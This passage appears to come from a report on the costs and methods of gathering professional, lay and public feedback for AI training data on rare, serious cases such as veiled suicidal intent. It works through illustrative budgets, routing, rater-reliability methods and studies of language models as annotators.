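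The developer could also pay lay raters $0.50 per message to read the flagged messages first, then send only the suspicious ones to professionals. Suppose the lay raters miss 20% of the true cases and pass on 5% of the false alarms. All these figures are invented for illustration.

| | Professionals read every flagged message | Lay raters read them first |
|---|---|---|
| Lay readings | None | $28,000 |
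| First professional reading | $1,401,000 | $79,400 |
| Two further readings of each true case | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | About $1.43 million | About $127,500 |
| True cases found | 500 | 400 |
| Cost per true case | $2,850 | $320 |

In the first column, about 97% of the money pays professionals to read false alarms. Judging the 500 true cases three times each costs only $37,500. The work would also take one professional more than five years, so the developer would need a large team whatever its budget.

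Lay triage saves money, but the 100 cases it misses may be the ones for which the developer wanted professionals. Suppose that 400 of the 500 cases are explicit and 100 are veiled, such as a user who asks how to find a new home for a dog "before the end of the month". If lay raters catch 95% of the explicit cases and 20% of the veiled ones, they pass on 380 and 20. The total is still 400, but the share of veiled cases has fallen from 20% to 5%. The resulting training data would contain many open statements of intent and few hints.

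The developer could scan five times as many messages to get back to 100 veiled cases. That would cost about $640,000, still less than half the price of using professionals throughout. But all 100 would be cases that a lay rater can recognise, so the developer would still lack the ones that lay raters miss. The filter has the same weakness, since the 56 or so cases it missed are probably not a random selection either.

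Checking the lay raters' rejections is also expensive. They rejected about 53,000 messages, of which 100 are true cases. Having a professional read 1,000 of the rejected messages would cost $25,000 and would be expected to turn up about two true cases.

It may be better to ask lay raters to pass along to professionals any message where they can't confidently rule out a risk of suicide, rather than to decide whether the risk is present. If they missed only 5% of the true cases but passed along 20% of the false alarms, the total cost would be about $341,000 for 475 cases. Improving the filter might help even more. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary messages instead of 1%, professionals could read everything it flagged for about $176,000 in total, and no cases would be lost through lay raters' mistakes.

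These totals don't include the cost of the filter. Scanning 5.6 million messages would cost about $14,000 at the highest price for a model run on the researchers' own computers, and $2 million at the GPT-5.2 Pro price, which is more than the cost of all the professionals. A developer would therefore use a cheap model for the first pass, and could then spend about $20,000 to run an expensive one on the 56,000 flagged messages.

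Having professionals write the cases avoids the search. If a case took an hour to write and two colleagues read it, 500 cases would cost about $100,000. Nobody would have to read users' private conversations, and the developer could order as many veiled cases as it wanted. However, a psychiatrist might write a patient who is more articulate than most people in a crisis and mentions the relevant symptoms in one tidy message. Real users make typos, change the subject and leave out what matters. The writers could learn what such messages look like from a few dozen real cases, at a small fraction of the cost of finding 500.

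### Sending each item to the right rater

Routing means deciding, item by item, whether a lay rater, a professional or a model should judge it. In principle, an item should go to a professional when

(chance of a lay error − chance of a professional error) × harm done by an error > extra cost of the professional

Suppose that lay raters are wrong about 10% of items, professionals are wrong about 2%, and a professional costs $24.50 more per item. The professional is worth paying for if an error does more than about $306 worth of harm. A bad summary of a play does less harm than that, but a bad reply to a suicidal user clearly does enough to justify paying for a professional, even one who is only slightly more accurate than lay raters. But the developer has to estimate both error rates before anyone has judged the item.

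Most routing methods use uncertainty as a substitute for this calculation. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes one that accepts a cheap source's label when the source's uncertainty is below a threshold and pays an expert otherwise. The method can also learn which of several cheap sources to use for each kind of item, taking their prices into account. If a cheap label costs $0.50, an expert label costs $25 and 10% of items go to the expert, the average cost is $2.95 per item.

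The aim is for the labels as a whole to be approximately right with high probability, which is a weak guarantee for rare cases. If a developer tolerates errors in 1% of a million labels, 10,000 labels can be wrong. A dilemma that occurs once in 10,000 items accounts for only 100 labels, so all of them could be wrong within that limit. *CrowdAgent* has the same limitation. It gives most items to models and keeps human experts for ambiguous ones, and its cost comparison measures the cost of reaching an overall accuracy of 88.45%.

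Using uncertainty to decide which cases professionals review also misses confident mistakes. A lay rater who doesn't know the danger of stopping a sedative suddenly won't feel unsure about a reply that recommends it, and a model trained on such raters' labels may be just as confident. A developer can avoid this by sending some topics, such as medication and custody, to professionals regardless of how certain the raters or the model are.

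*RLTHF* (2025) looks for mistakes in a different way. A general-purpose language model first labels all the data, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels. The reward model then scores the same data, and people correct the labels in clusters where the scores suggest mistakes. The developer retrains the reward model and repeats the process. The researchers say this matches the quality of fully human labelling with less than half the human effort. It works when the language model's mistakes conflict with its other labels. If the model has made the same mistake about every veiled message, the scores won't reveal it.

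Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to find a reward model's mistakes. Their method has two stages, and the first repeats the following steps eight times:

- Human annotators label a set of comparisons under a strict protocol. They may use search engines and language models but must make the final decision themselves.
- The researchers train a reward model on labels from language models and test it against the human labels.
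- For each human-labelled comparison, they retrieve similar unlabelled ones. They take eight if the reward model got the comparison wrong, and fewer the more confident it was in the right answer.
- Several language models label the retrieved comparisons after seeing similar examples that humans have labelled.

The first stage produced about a million comparisons. In the second, the reward models from the first stage and the language models filtered and relabelled tens of millions more without human help. The researchers trained their final models on 26 million comparisons. One of these models, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), averaged 79.3 on seven tests of reward models. The best earlier open model in their table averaged 73.8 and was almost nine times larger.

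The annotators in this project were not clinicians or ethicists, but the design would suit professional feedback. If a psychiatrist found one mistake, the system would automatically look for eight similar comparisons. However, it could copy the psychiatrist's peculiarities as efficiently as their corrections. It would also retrieve the eight nearest comparisons even if none were similar, which is likely when the case is rare.

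Before sending a disputed item to a professional, a developer should also find out why the raters disagree. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of bad labels. The annotator may have ignored the instructions, the instructions may be unclear, the item may contain too little information, the answer may depend on the annotator's values, or the annotator may be the wrong kind of person for the task. A professional is the natural remedy only for the last. For example, if nothing in a message shows whether the user is 14 or 40, paying a psychiatrist $25 only adds another guess.

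### Asking the crowd first

Searching for rare dilemmas is very similar to a problem in medicine. Doctors reviewing the medical evidence on a question have to read thousands of summaries to find the 5% or so that are relevant, and missing a relevant one is worse than reading an irrelevant one. *Combining Crowd and Expert Labels using Decision Theoretic Active Learning* (Nguyen, Wallace and Lease, 2015) describes an early experiment that divided this work between crowdworkers and experts. It used active learning, which means choosing which items to label instead of taking them at random.

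Their system starts with 100 crowd-labelled summaries. At each step, it can send a new summary to five crowdworkers or send an expert one that the crowd has already judged. For each possible action, it estimates how much the expected loss would fall and divides that by the price. It then picks an action at random, with better-value actions more likely to be chosen, so that it keeps exploring.

In a simplified example, the crowd has called one summary irrelevant, with a 5% chance of being wrong. The penalty for a miss is 200 points, so the expected loss is 10 points. An expert could eliminate that loss for 100 units of money, saving 0.1 points per unit. A second summary, which nobody has judged, has an expected loss of 2 points. Five crowdworkers could halve that loss for 5 units, saving 0.2 points per unit. The system would therefore be twice as likely to ask the crowd about the second summary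 as to ask the expert about the first. If the penalty for a miss on the first summary were 1,000 points, the expert would be better value.

Nguyen and colleagues report that the method consistently did better than simpler strategies on real data. It treats experts as infallible, which was reasonable because reviewers agree on 96 to 97% of such decisions. Psychiatrists judging replies about suicide agree far less, so one psychiatrist's answer would not reduce the expected loss to zero. The method also never sends an item straight to an expert, which saves money if the crowd's errors are scattered, but not if nearly everyone makes the same error.

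More recent results cast doubt on whether selecting items carefully is worth the trouble. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, none of four active learning strategies reliably beat random selection. The researchers could buy 25,000 labels from a language model for $29, while the complete set of human labels cost $316. Three of the four classifiers they trained did best with the language model's labels, and the fourth did better with the human ones. Hate speech must have been fairly common in that data, though, or random selection would have found too few examples. It would find too few rare dilemmas for the same reason.

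### Checking the lay raters

Professionals could check a sample of the lay raters' work instead of judging items themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, call this the standard method in the industry and argue that it works badly for preferences. When both answers are acceptable, a careful rater may disagree with a careful expert because their tastes differ.

Their model of a rater shows why this matters. On each item, the rater either pays attention and expresses a real preference or doesn't and in effect tosses a coin. Suppose that 70% of attentive people prefer answer A. Two attentive people agree with a probability of

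0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

A rater who tosses a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. To distinguish a rater who agrees 58% of the time from one who tosses a coin with reasonable confidence, an expert would have to check about 240 items. At $25 per item, that would cost $6,000 per rater, or $240,000 for a team of 40.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing raters with themselves instead, by showing each rater the same pair twice, some time apart. If an attentive rater repeats their choice 90% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time, eight repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart with similar confidence, and cost a few dollars. Few projects do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported whether annotators agreed with themselves. One of their interviewees called such checks "low-hanging fruit", and another had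 not heard of anyone doing them.

Self-consistency is weak evidence that a rater is right. Someone who always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and so is someone who always tells people to throw their sedatives away. If the developer pays a bonus for consistency, raters may adopt such a rule on purpose. Liu and colleagues recommend a bonus, and they calculate that, as the number of checks grows, a bonus proportional to measured quality approaches the ideal faster than an all-or-nothing payment. But that calculation is only useful if the measure captures the quality the developer wants.

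Expert checks are better suited to questions with a right answer, such as whether a dose is dangerous. But a random sample of 240 items has about a 98% chance of missing a dilemma that occurs once in 10,000 items. A developer would do better to mix known cases into each rater's work, with answers that several professionals have agreed on beforehand.

### Estimating reliability during training

A developer can also let the training algorithm work out whom to trust. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, give each rater i a reliability βᵢ between 0 and 1, which the model learns along with everything else. If an item has K possible labels, the method assumes that

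P(rater i gives label y) = βᵢ × P(model gives label y) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

A rater with a reliability of 1 always gives the label a perfectly trained model would give, and a rater with a reliability of 0 guesses. Suppose the labels are "safe" and "dangerous", the model currently gives "dangerous" a 10% chance, and a rater labels the reply "dangerous". If the rater's reliability is 0.9, the method calculates only a 14% chance of that label, so the label changes the model considerably. If the reliability is 0.1, the chance is 46%, and the method treats the label as a guess. The first rater's label changes the model about 30 times as strongly as the second's.

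Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on four datasets with real crowd labels. On the three where raters differed widely in quality, their method beat the strongest alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. On question-answering tests with simulated errors, it beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 comparisons. The real datasets somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers kept only the raters who agreed most and least with the reference labels. The models were also small, with at most 780 million parameters.

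This method could discount the professional's label in the cases where it matters most. Suppose nine lay raters believe it is safe to stop a sedative suddenly and one psychiatrist knows it isn't. The simplest explanation of their labels is that the nine are reliable and the psychiatrist is guessing. Adding lay raters makes this problem worse, as it does with a majority vote. The hardest simulated errors in the study followed a pattern specific to each rater, not one that most raters shared.

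Another difficulty is that the method estimates a rater's reliability mostly from common tasks. A rater who judges thousands of office emails carefully will get a high reliability score, and the method will then give that rater's judgments about sedatives a high weight too. Ghiasvand and colleagues offer a version that estimates a separate reliability for each task, so a psychiatrist's judgments could get a high weight on medication and a low one on custody. But a rare task provides few labels for that estimate. For such tasks, it seems safer to measure lay raters against items that professionals have already judged, as Nguyen and colleagues did, than to rely on the algorithm to identify the experts.

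None of these results comes from moral dilemmas. In the closest tests, raters judged whether short texts were personal attacks, toxic comments or hate speech. Those labels involve value judgments, but raters did not have to choose between two serious harms. The methods also need a reference answer to measure success against, and some dilemmas may not have one.

### What the public adds

Better routing and checking improve accuracy, but they don't show whether the raters represent the people who use a model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to include a wider range of perspectives. The company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, how its models should behave. It then compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the behaviour the company wants.

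Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best behaviour is debatable. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their choices, scored some criteria and wrote others of their own. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to reflect different opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

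OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to pay attention to indirect suicidal intent. The automated method could handle many more participants, but it missed this point, which concerns a rare and serious kind of case.

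The company then reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. In Coyne's terms, the public supplied evidence about its views but had no authority over the result. OpenAI acknowledges that participants had to read English, and that it chose the prompts and didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. Participants also judged each question in isolation, so someone could, for instance, approve of erotic content without being asked to consider how it might affect children's safety.

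A sample of a thousand people also gives imprecise estimates for individual countries. Outside the United States, the average country had about 37 participants. If half of those 37 favoured a policy, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, even if they were a random sample of their country. To have a good chance of detecting that 50% of one group and 40% of another consider a reply unsafe, a developer would need about 385 people from each. With six groups at $0.50 a rating, that would cost more than $1,100 for one reply, or over half a million dollars for one reply to each of 500 cases. It makes more sense to ask a broad sample about general policies, or to spread the ratings over many cases and look at average differences, than to have every group judge every reply.

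### Who should decide what

Like the arguments about expertise, these costs favor having professionals estimate what is likely to happen after each response and having the public decide which outcomes matter most. Each group would make the judgments it has the better claim to make, and the professionals, who cost more, would answer fewer questions. For example, a developer could ask the public once whether a chatbot should ever alert a relative against a user's wishes, and ask clinicians about the many situations in which the question arises.

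The division depends on the professionals answering first. In an invented example, clinicians estimate what would happen if ChatGPT alerted a relative in 1,000 cases of apparent danger. Their estimates of how many suicide attempts the alerts would prevent range from 2 to 10, and they expect about 100 people to stop confiding in anyone. A public panel might accept that loss of trust to prevent 10 attempts but not to prevent 2. The panel has the final word, but its decision depends on which clinician it believes. When professionals disagree about the facts, as they often do about suicide, their estimates therefore settle part of the decision.

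Whoever writes the briefing can also influence the panel's decision. In the experiments on philosophers, people made different choices depending on whether the text described outcomes as lives saved or as deaths. A clinician could sway a panel in the same way without stating anything false. The developer could have two professionals with different outlooks write separate briefings, but this would cost more.

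A representative sample may also include very few of the people the decision affects most. At the rate OpenAI estimated, a random sample of 1,000 ChatGPT users would include only one or two who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Many more would have been suicidal at some time in their lives, but the majority could still outvote them. People who have been suicidal know something about the consequences that clinicians may not, and they have a stronger interest in the outcome than most of the public. They don't clearly fit on either side of the division between facts and values, so a developer would have to recruit them separately.

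Some questions don't fit either group. If the law requires a company to report a threat, the public can't vote to remove that duty. Other decisions are too urgent for a panel. An AI agent that has to choose between patient records and bedside monitors needs a rule that people wrote in advance, and they will already have combined estimates and values in ways that are hard to separate.

### Models in place of professionals

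If language models could judge as well as professionals, most of these costs would disappear. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, at $0.36 a reading, costs about one-seventieth as much as a professional at $25.

The first systematic tests of language models as expert annotators were discouraging. In *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave four models the written guidelines for six labelling tasks in finance, medicine and law. The models' average accuracy ranged from 56.7% to 67.8%, which the researchers described as 32 to 43% behind human experts. That overstates the gap because it compares the models with a perfect score. Experts supplied the reference labels, but an individual expert who repeated the task would not match all of them either.

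*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 1,000 items from five datasets. Accuracy varied greatly with the task. The best score for recognising types of contract clause was 86.5%, but the best standard model scored only 47.5% at identifying the function of a passage in a court decision. Asking the standard models to reason step by step lowered their average accuracy slightly. Models built for reasoning did a little better, but the difference was rarely statistically significant.

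The researchers also had three models discuss the items that the models had labeled differently. After two rounds, the models agreed almost perfectly on all five datasets. Their accuracy rose too, but it stayed below what it would have been if they had always settled on the right answer when one of them started with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever changed its answer, whether it was right or wrong. A developer who took the models' agreement as a sign of quality would have been too confident in their labels.

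These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model could do now. More recent evidence is more favourable. In the study of supportive replies, for example, language models given written definitions came closer to the clinicians' view of endorsing than the average lay rater did. But none of the tasks in finance, medicine and law required an ethical judgment, and doing better at contracts wouldn't show that a model can weigh a user's privacy against their safety.

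Even an accurate judgment from a model may also be the wrong kind of evidence. Harvey and colleagues point out that a model's answer is unsuitable when the task is to learn what people prefer. Human and model judgments are already hard to keep separate. Two of the paper's interviewees had trouble stopping crowdworkers from using language models, and the paper cites research in which people who labelled alongside a model adopted labels they would not have chosen on their own. Professionals who review a model's judgments might do the same, especially when they are tired. They could record their own judgment before seeing the model's, but then they would save less time.

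For questions about consequences, the best use of professionals may be to test the judging model that replaces them. If the model catches every danger in a random sample of 59 dangerous replies, a developer can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 5% of such dangers. At the prices in the illustrative budget, 59 cases would cost about $19,000 with lay triage and $168,000 without it. The cheaper sample would contain few of the veiled cases, so a model could pass the test and still miss them. The developer would also have to repeat the test with new replies whenever the chatbot changed, because a new version may make mistakes that are new to the judging model.
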